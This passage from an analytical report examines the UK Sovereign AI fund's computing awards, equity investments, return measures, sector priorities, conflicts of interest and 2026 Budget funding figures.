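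The location of the computer is part of what Cosine sells. Li said in the UK government's announcement that the award meant the company could train its model on sovereign infrastructure "for the first time". Cosine had already trained models elsewhere, so the award probably changed where it trains and how large a model it attempts, but not whether it could train one.

Several founders made bigger claims. Evans said public computing made Cursive's research possible, and Solanki said the award, together with British universities, had made the UK the right place for Prima Mente's work. Founders who have just accepted free computing time have good reason to praise it, so a more useful test is whether the companies kept doing the same work after it ran out.

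Any research that the six awards pushed off the public supercomputers also counts against them.

#### Doubleword: from computing time to a customer

Doubleword offers the clearest link between state backing and a later result. Its engineers could tune software for Isambard-AI's unusual nodes only by working on the machine. They reported a threefold improvement, which the Cabinet Office later cited when it gave the company a £2 million contract. No private investor could have provided the machine or the government contract.

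The contract is worth about £1.3 million a year, which is modest for a company with several private backers, but a supplier to banks and hospitals needs the kind of reference a government department can provide. Even here, Doubleword could have won the contract without the fund's earlier support, since companies apply for these contracts separately and it already had customers and a working product, though it would have had less to show.

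### Whether the public shares the gain

Wise describes the fund as one in which the taxpayer takes the loss and keeps the upside. Michael Gaffney, a spokesperson for the fund, went further in EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026), saying the fund wants to create a return for the Exchequer "and it will". Nobody can know that yet. If a fund put £5 million into each of 20 companies, twelve might fail, five might return the £5 million, two might return £25 million each and one might return £100 million. The public would then get back £175 million on its £100 million. If the company that returned £100 million had failed too, the public would have lost £25 million.

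Small stakes limit the gain even if a company is hugely successful. A £10 million holding in Ineffable would repay the whole £500 million only if the company's value grew fiftyfold, to about $255 billion, or by more if it issued new shares in the meantime.

Taylor gave the committee two standard measures of a venture fund's return:

- DPI = cash returned ÷ cash invested
- TVPI = (cash returned + estimated value of the remaining shares) ÷ cash invested

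The British Business Bank then valued its equity investments at £1.35 for every £1 invested, but Taylor pointed out that most of this was an estimate, not cash. Sovereign AI will face the same problem for years. Its estimated return will rise whenever one of its companies raises money at a higher price, so a boom in AI investment would make the fund look successful before it had sold any shares.

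A good return would not show that state backing added anything either. The fund could make ten times its money on Ineffable without having changed anything about the company. It could also lose its whole investment in a company that would never have started without the fund and that trained 50 engineers before it closed. The aim of earning a return partly conflicts with the aim of adding something, because public money adds most where private investors are unwilling to invest, and they often have good reasons.

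#### Stakes that nobody can see

Outsiders cannot calculate the public's return without knowing what the fund paid and how much it owns. Keeping both secret is reasonable while a company is negotiating with other investors, but less so years later. British Business Bank's *Future Fund Portfolio Overview*, a regular report on a state scheme set up during the pandemic, names the companies in which the scheme holds shares and counts the insolvencies among its investments. The scheme had 645 such shareholdings at a recent update. Sovereign AI could also report regularly, publishing the total it has invested and the estimated value of its shares without revealing the terms of any single deal.

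The size of the state's holding in Ineffable could still become public, because British private companies generally have to file details of their shareholders and new share issues at Companies House.

#### An early test of first refusal

If Quantum Zeitgeist was right that Odyssey was among the companies that signed, Odyssey's June round was an early test of the fund's rights of first refusal. In late July, EMEA Finance listed the fund's three equity investments as Callosum, Ineffable and Isomorphic Labs. Odyssey was not among them, so the fund probably either declined to invest or had no right that covered the round.

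At Odyssey's valuation of $1.45 billion, £10 million would have bought less than one per cent of the company, so declining the investment may have been sensible. But taxpayers helped Odyssey shortly before a large rise in its value and received none of the gain. They could still benefit through taxes, jobs and better technology, though these benefits are harder to trace to the award.

### How to measure additionality

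The government has promised an evaluation but given little detail. Asked in May how it would judge value for money, Narayan told Parliament that there would be "robust monitoring and evaluation" of how well the fund grows companies and anchors them in the UK, mobilises private capital and strengthens the wider AI industry. Narayan did not give a date, a method or a comparison group. The board of British Technology Investments is to review performance, and a separate strategy board oversees the whole programme. According to Sifted, Wise, the fund's chair, also posts quarterly progress updates on his own blog, though these are not evaluations.

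"Mobilising private capital" could be a very misleading measure. If the fund put £10 million into each of Ineffable and Callosum, it could point to more than £40 from other investors for every £1 of its own. Kendall (2025) told a Commons committee that another government research programme aimed to attract £3 of private money for every £1 of public money. The fund's ratio would be far higher mainly because it joined one very large round that was going ahead anyway. The British Business Bank also invested in Ineffable, so it could count the same billion dollars again.

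If the fund scores every application for supercomputer time, a much better method is to compare companies that narrowly won time with companies that narrowly missed it. If the cut-off was 70, applicants scoring 71 and 69 would probably be much alike, so a later difference between many such pairs would be mostly due to the award. Evaluators could look at whether each company completed its project, how many people it employed in Britain and whether it raised more money. They would also need to know which rejected companies bought computing time elsewhere.

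The main obstacle to measuring the effect of an award is the small number of companies. If half of the rejected companies would raise another round within two years, and an award lifted that to 70 per cent, evaluators would need about 93 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The fund had received just over 200 applications by June, and only those near the cut-off are useful for this comparison. The fund could learn more from them by choosing at random among borderline applicants, as the government's open access call for the same supercomputers already allows.

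Kendall's letter shows that the government can estimate what its support adds. It cites evidence that, in the six years after companies received their first public research grant, their employment grew by 21 per cent and their turnover by 23 per cent relative to similar firms without support. Those firms were similar in ways that researchers could measure, but they may still have differed in ambition or the quality of their ideas, which are what a venture investor tries to judge.

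The share purchases are harder to evaluate because there are so few and each is different. Before each deal, the fund could at least record how much money other investors had already promised, whether they would go ahead without the state, and what the company planned to do if the fund didn't invest. A record made then would be more reliable than what founders or investors remembered five years later.

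## What the choices show about the fund's priorities

By early December 2026, Sovereign AI had announced investments in nine companies and had given six others only computing time. The choices suggest a preference for computing infrastructure and a growing interest in defence. They are an imperfect guide to the fund's priorities, though, because it could pick only from companies that applied for computing time or were raising money.

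### The first eight by sector

The table puts each of the first eight companies in the priority sector it fits best, based on the descriptions on Sovereign AI's website.

| Company | Closest sector | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Compute and infrastructure | Clearly, since the sector includes software that coordinates chips |
| Doubleword | Compute and infrastructure | Well, though it also sells tools for governing models |
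| Cursive | Foundation models | Uncertainly, because its first product may be software that adapts to each user |
| Odyssey | Foundation models | Well, though its latest model controls robots and vehicles |
| Ineffable | Foundation models | Well on method, less well on cost |
| Prima Mente | Health and life sciences | Clearly |
| Twig Bio | Scientific discovery | Uncertainly, because engineering microbes is also a life science |
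| Cosine | None | Defence has no sector of its own |

Ineffable's method is new, but the foundation models sector is meant for work that needs only a modest budget. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, so it presumably expects to spend heavily on computing. Twig Bio goes under scientific discovery because that sector covers protein engineering and automated laboratories, and the company makes ingredients rather than treatments.

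Cosine is training a large model, but it plans to adapt an existing one, which is not the kind of new design the fund asks for. Cosine fits better in a category the fund added to its call for supercomputer applications, for "dual-use" systems with both civilian and military uses.

None of the eight companies focuses mainly on trust, safety and assurance. Doubleword comes closest with its governance tools, but its main business is cheap inference. The gap is surprising because the fund calls trust "the question everything else depends on" on its website.

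Part of the gap is probably due to the supercomputer awards, which required applicants to show that they needed a supercomputer. A company that tests other people's models usually needs far less computing than one that trains its own. It is also possible that few such companies applied. When Sovereign AI described its applicants in June, it listed builders of models, scientific tools, computing infrastructure, cybersecurity tools and drug discovery platforms, but nobody working on AI safety or assurance.

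The government also funds this work through the AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. The institute received another £120 million in the autumn Budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which also reports £60 million for Sovereign AI.

### The seven investments after April

The fund made its first two investments, in Callosum and Ineffable, in April. Seven more followed. The government keeps the amounts secret, so the last column shows what £10 million, the top of the fund's typical range, would have bought.

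| Company | Announced | What it makes | Valuation | Share for £10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | May | AI for designing medicines | Unclear | Unclear |
| CuspAI | July | AI for designing materials | $2.6 billion | 0.5% |
| OLIX | August | Chips for running AI models | Over $1 billion | Under 1.4% |
| Augur | October | Software that analyses security cameras and other sensors | Unclear | Unclear |
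| Potential Sciences | November | AI for chemistry, based on physics | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fractile | November | Chips for running AI models | Over £5 billion | Under 0.2% |
| Agon | November | Simulated battlefields for training and testing defence AI | $450 million | 3% |

Three of the seven companies work on science. Demis Hassabis, who also runs Google DeepMind, founded Isomorphic Labs to build on AlphaFold, the DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins. *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*, from the UK government, says Isomorphic is developing several models that together form a "drug design engine". CuspAI wants to do something similar for materials. A battery maker, for example, would specify the properties it needs, and CuspAI's models would propose materials that might have them.

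Potential Sciences can train AI on quantum chemistry calculations instead of waiting for experiments, which is an unusual way to get data. These calculations work out how the electrons in a molecule behave, so chemists can predict the molecule's shape and reactions without making it. They are normally very expensive, but Potential Sciences has rewritten the software to run efficiently on GPUs, and the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) says its approach could make them 100 times cheaper. This could ease the kind of data shortage that limited Twig Bio's CANOPY, although it is much easier to calculate how one molecule behaves than how much vanillin a living microbe will make.

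Potential Sciences also best matches what the fund says it does. Sovereign AI wrote in May that it usually invests early, "where our backing can have an outsized impact". Potential Sciences was raising a seed round, and the fund gave it supercomputer time as well as money. CuspAI and Fractile were raising later rounds, a Series B and a Series C, and neither was short of investors. CuspAI's valuation had risen fivefold in ten months, according to Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* (2026), and two American venture firms led its round.

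#### How much the numbers can show

Counting each of the 15 companies once, in its closest sector, gives the following totals:

- four in computing infrastructure (Callosum, Doubleword, OLIX and Fractile)
- three in foundation models (Cursive, Odyssey and Ineffable)
- three in health (Prima Mente, Isomorphic and Potential Sciences)
- three in defence and security (Cosine, Augur and Agon)
- two in scientific discovery (Twig Bio and CuspAI)
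- none in trust, safety and assurance.

A fund with no priorities could easily have produced these totals. If it had picked each company's sector at random from the six groups, with equal odds, at least one group would have had four or more companies 93 per cent of the time, and at least one would have been empty 36 per cent of the time.

In its May strategy, the fund promised to build a "sovereign edge" by concentrating its money where Britain can lead the world. Its choices so far are evenly spread and do not look very concentrated, but the amounts are not public and might show that a few investments are much larger than the rest. The totals alone are not enough to show that the fund has a particular priority.

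### Computing infrastructure

The choices suggest most strongly that computing infrastructure is a priority. Callosum was the fund's first investment, and the four infrastructure companies all aim to make AI cheaper to run.

The companies could also be useful to each other. OLIX is designing a family of chips that each specialise in one part of running a model, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). These could help fill the gap in single-stage inference chips that Finn, of Doubleword, described. Customers who buy several kinds of chip will need software to divide the work between them, which Callosum sells. But OLIX may provide this software itself, since Sovereign AI (2026) reports that the company is designing almost the whole system, including the coordinating software.

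The fund's priorities are hard to separate from the government's, because ministers were also promoting chips in other ways. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, argued that a country has to lead in hardware to lead in AI. On 6 December the government announced £146.8 million of advance orders with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, a British company whose processors use light. An advance order guarantees a young company a customer before its product is ready. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) indicates that hardware from Fractile and Lumai will go into the AI Research Resource, so start-ups backed by the fund may train their models on that hardware.

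These orders are worth nearly three times the £49.8 million the fund had for buying shares in the 2026–27 financial year. The state is therefore likely to matter more to a chip company as a customer than as a shareholder.

The fund's commitment to chips is almost certainly much smaller than one report suggests. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* repeats a claim in *The Telegraph* that the fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds" in Fractile. That would be several times the fund's share budget for the year and at least 20 times its advertised maximum of £10 million. *The Telegraph* may have confused the fund's contribution with the whole round, which was worth over £500 million and included the British Business Bank and several private investors.

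### Founders with strong records

The fund cares about who runs a company. Sovereign AI (2026) wrote more about the two founders' careers in its CuspAI announcement than about how the technology works. Chad Edwards, the chief executive, had helped a quantum computing company grow from 14 employees to more than 550. Max Welling, the chief technology officer, co-invented the variational autoencoder, an influential method for generating data such as images.

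Strong research records are also common among the first eight companies. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, Evans was a senior scientist at DeepMind, and researchers founded both Callosum and Doubleword. Investors had little else to judge Ineffable by, so they relied mostly on Silver's record.

But the later choices suggest that the fund values a record of building companies at least as much. James Dacombe, who was 25 when OLIX raised $220 million earlier in the year, had already founded a neurotechnology company. Joséphine Kant, who led the fund's investment team at the time, recalled leaving their first meeting convinced that Dacombe would be "one of the most important founders of his generation". Agon's founders are Tristam Constant, a former army officer, and Junaid Hussain, who co-founded another defence company worth over $1 billion.

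This preference does little to distinguish Sovereign AI from other investors. Most early-stage venture funds judge companies largely by their founders, because a young company has few sales to examine. An outsider would have to compare the companies Sovereign AI chose with those it turned down to tell whether it gives founders unusual weight, and the list of rejected companies is secret.

### Defence and security

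The evidence that defence is a priority for the fund has become much stronger since April. Two of its last four investments, Augur and Agon, are in defence or security. The government's April headline mentioned drug discovery and supercomputing but not defence, although one of the first seven companies, Cosine, has customers involved in the nuclear deterrent.

Augur's software, meant for public spaces and critical infrastructure, uses AI to spot unusual behaviour and follow an incident from one camera or sensor to the next. The fund is also giving the company time on Isambard-AI to train on larger datasets, according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in security start-up Augur*. The Next Web (2026) reported in March that Augur had raised $15 million from a group led by Plural, which also led Callosum's first round.

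Agon is more directly military. Developers have to do much of their defence AI training in the real world, which is slow and expensive. Agon is building a "virtual battlefield" where developers could run a drone attack thousands of times, or cut a system's communications and see whether it still works. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) describes testing as part of Agon's purpose, so Agon is the closest company in the portfolio to an assurance company.

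The Agon deal was the first that Sovereign AI made alongside the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a separate state fund for technologies with security uses. This slightly weakens the case that defence is a priority for Sovereign AI, because the government could already put more money into defence start-ups through the other fund. But Sovereign AI's procurement competition, which HM Treasury announced in August, covers cyber and national security as well as health.

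The timing makes it hard to tell whose priority this is. Both investments came after Burnham became Prime Minister and AI policy moved to the Cabinet Office in July. The new government may have wanted more defence work, or the fund may have found two good companies that were raising money that autumn. The fund's list of priority sectors still has no heading for defence.

### Computing time as a way to find investments

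Giving companies computing time could be a cheap way for the fund to get to know them before buying shares. Most of the six agreed to give the fund first refusal on a future investment, and the fund would learn a lot about the quality of a company's work from how it used half a million GPU-hours.

The fund does not appear to have used any of these rights by December 2026. Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers*, a jobs page from August, lists five companies in which the fund held shares: OLIX, CuspAI, Ineffable, Isomorphic and Callosum. None of April's six computing recipients is among them, or among the four companies in which the fund invested that autumn. The fund could have bought shares without announcing it, but that seems unlikely because it has publicised its other investments heavily.

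This is only weak evidence against the idea that the awards are for scouting. Start-ups often go a year or more between funding rounds, and Odyssey is the only one of the six known to have raised money since April. If the others all raise new rounds and the fund still hasn't invested in any of them, the rights will look much less important than the government suggested.

In the later investments, the fund appears to use computing time to win a place in deals rather than to find them. Augur and Potential Sciences received computing time together with the fund's investment, as an extra that private investors could not match.

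The government also appears to have been slow to name more companies that receive only computing time. In April the fund had thirty more companies in the pipeline for supercomputer access, according to Mishcon de Reya. By 3 August, the Cabinet Office counted 11 backed companies in total, five of which had received investment. The other six were presumably the ones named in April.

### Who the fund could choose from

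The fund's choices show its priorities clearly only if it had plenty of alternatives. It had a reasonably wide field for computing time, with over 200 applications in about three months. At a steady rate, around 100 would have arrived before the government announced the first six awards, less than seven weeks after the call opened. The real number was probably lower because the launch itself attracted attention, but the fund most likely still rejected or postponed many more companies than it chose.

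Those companies had heard about the call within a few weeks, had a project ready and needed a supercomputer. Companies that train large models are more likely to meet those conditions, so the group was not a balanced sample of British AI. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the fund's preferences from the fact that all six recipients do heavy computing.

The choice of investments is also limited because a fund that invests alongside private investors usually has to wait until a company is raising money and other investors want to take part. Investors were very keen on AI chips in 2026, so a fund that followed the market would have backed some chip companies even without a policy of supporting them.

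The fund also seems to draw on a fairly small network. Plural was an early backer of both Callosum and Augur. The American firm Lightspeed invested in both Ineffable and Fractile. Cursive, Ineffable and Isomorphic all have founders from DeepMind. Relying on a small network is normal in venture capital, where investors hear about companies from people they already know, but it could leave out good founders in places with fewer connections.

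The fund's nationality requirement rules out few candidates. The Cabinet Office says a company counts as anchored in the UK if its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of its staff are there. A company needs to meet only one of these criteria, so the fund can support businesses that are mainly foreign by other measures.

### Independence from ministers

Kendall told the launch audience that the fund's investment committee would make its own decisions "free from political interference". Narayan later told Parliament that the committee makes the great majority of investment decisions, but not all. According to Sovereign AI, grant applicants must score at least four out of five on each of the second-stage criteria, after which the committee scores their strategic fit and makes the final decision.

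There is no sign that a minister picked any of the 15 companies. Ministers still have a lot of influence over the kind of company that gets picked, because they set the fund's budget and can change its remit. In October the Chancellor, John Healey, announced that the fund would move into a new sector.

Ministers could also influence the fund's choices indirectly. They announce its investments and decide how much money it gets next, which gives the committee a reason to favour companies that will attract good publicity, such as Isomorphic, a drug company run by a Nobel laureate. Isomorphic may well have deserved the investment on its merits, but outsiders cannot tell whether publicity played a part without seeing the committee's reasons.

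### Private interests

James Wise chairs the fund and is still a partner at Balderton, EMEA Finance reported in July. Balderton invests in the same kind of company, so conflicts of interest are bound to come up.

If Balderton owned 10 per cent of a start-up that was struggling to raise money, an investment by Sovereign AI at a good price would raise the value of Balderton's shares, and Wise could benefit personally. The usual remedy is recusal, so Wise would take no part in that decision. Recusal works less well if Balderton has no stake but would like one, because Wise, as the fund's chair, may see the confidential plans of companies that Balderton is thinking of backing, or that compete with companies it already owns.

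Suzanne Ashman, the fund's managing partner, spent ten years at the London venture firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, according to Sovereign AI (2026). Venture investors often keep a share of the profits from their old firm's investments, so leaving the firm does not always end a conflict of interest.

Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) describes a three-month, five-stage recruitment process with over 60 candidates. Members of the fund's team, other civil servants and outside experts interviewed the candidates. Ministers had no part in the decision because it was a civil service appointment. The statement says that Ashman is recused from any decision that may involve a real or perceived conflict with "personal or financial interests", and that the department's most senior official agreed the arrangements.

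This is a sensible rule, but the statement does not name the companies it applies to. The fund's announcements usually mention only the main investors in the latest round, so they would not reveal an older stake held by Balderton or LocalGlobe. 150sec had already asked for more openness about how the fund chooses companies. The fund's May strategy promised transparency about its areas of focus, which helps founders decide whether to apply but does not answer that criticism. The fund could answer it by publishing a list of recusals after each deal, with the name of the person who stepped aside and the reason, but not the price.

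Hiring experienced investors brings some conflicts of interest. A chair with no connections to British venture capital would have fewer conflicts but would also hear about fewer companies, and the fund needs people who already know the market to keep its promise to move quickly.

### The 2026 Budget: £60 million or £140 million?

The Treasury announced on 24 October that the fund would get another £60 million "to invest directly in promising UK AI companies". *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) gave the same figure on 28 October, the day of the Budget. By late November, the Cabinet Office was putting the increase at £140 million.

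The larger figure probably includes money for the fund's procurement scheme. The scheme's budget grew by £80 million between August and December, and adding the £60 million for investment gives exactly £140 million. However, Ingham reported before the Budget that the scheme would get only £60 million more. The remaining £20 million could have come from a late addition or from another budget.

Another possible explanation is that the figure is the sum of the three amounts Ingham listed: £60 million for the fund, £60 million for procurement and £18 million for a new chip design academy. These come to £138 million, which a press office might round up. This is less convincing because the academy is not part of the fund. Under either explanation, the new money for buying shares is £60 million.

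The fund's website now gives its size as "£600M+". This fits a total of £640 million better than £560 million, so the fund seems to count the procurement money too.

An extra £60 million would pay for another six to 12 investments of £5 million to £10 million each, and would raise the upper estimate of the money available for shares from £218 million to £278 million. The Budget also makes it less likely that the procurement scheme grew at the expense of share purchases, since at least most of the scheme's increase was new money.

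#### The sixth sector

The Budget also added physical and industrial AI to the fund's priorities, a sector that covers robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, and AI for factories, energy and logistics. The fund argues on its website that Britain has strong robotics research and the manufacturers to use it.

Odyssey would now fit this sector at least as well as foundation models, because its latest model controls robot arms, cars and drones. Agon, whose simulations train autonomous defence systems, would fit too. The government gave Odyssey its supercomputer time six months before the sector was added to the fund's list of priorities. It announced the Agon investment less than four weeks after the Budget, when the deal was probably already well advanced. In both cases, the fund seems to have chosen the company before it listed the sector as a priority.
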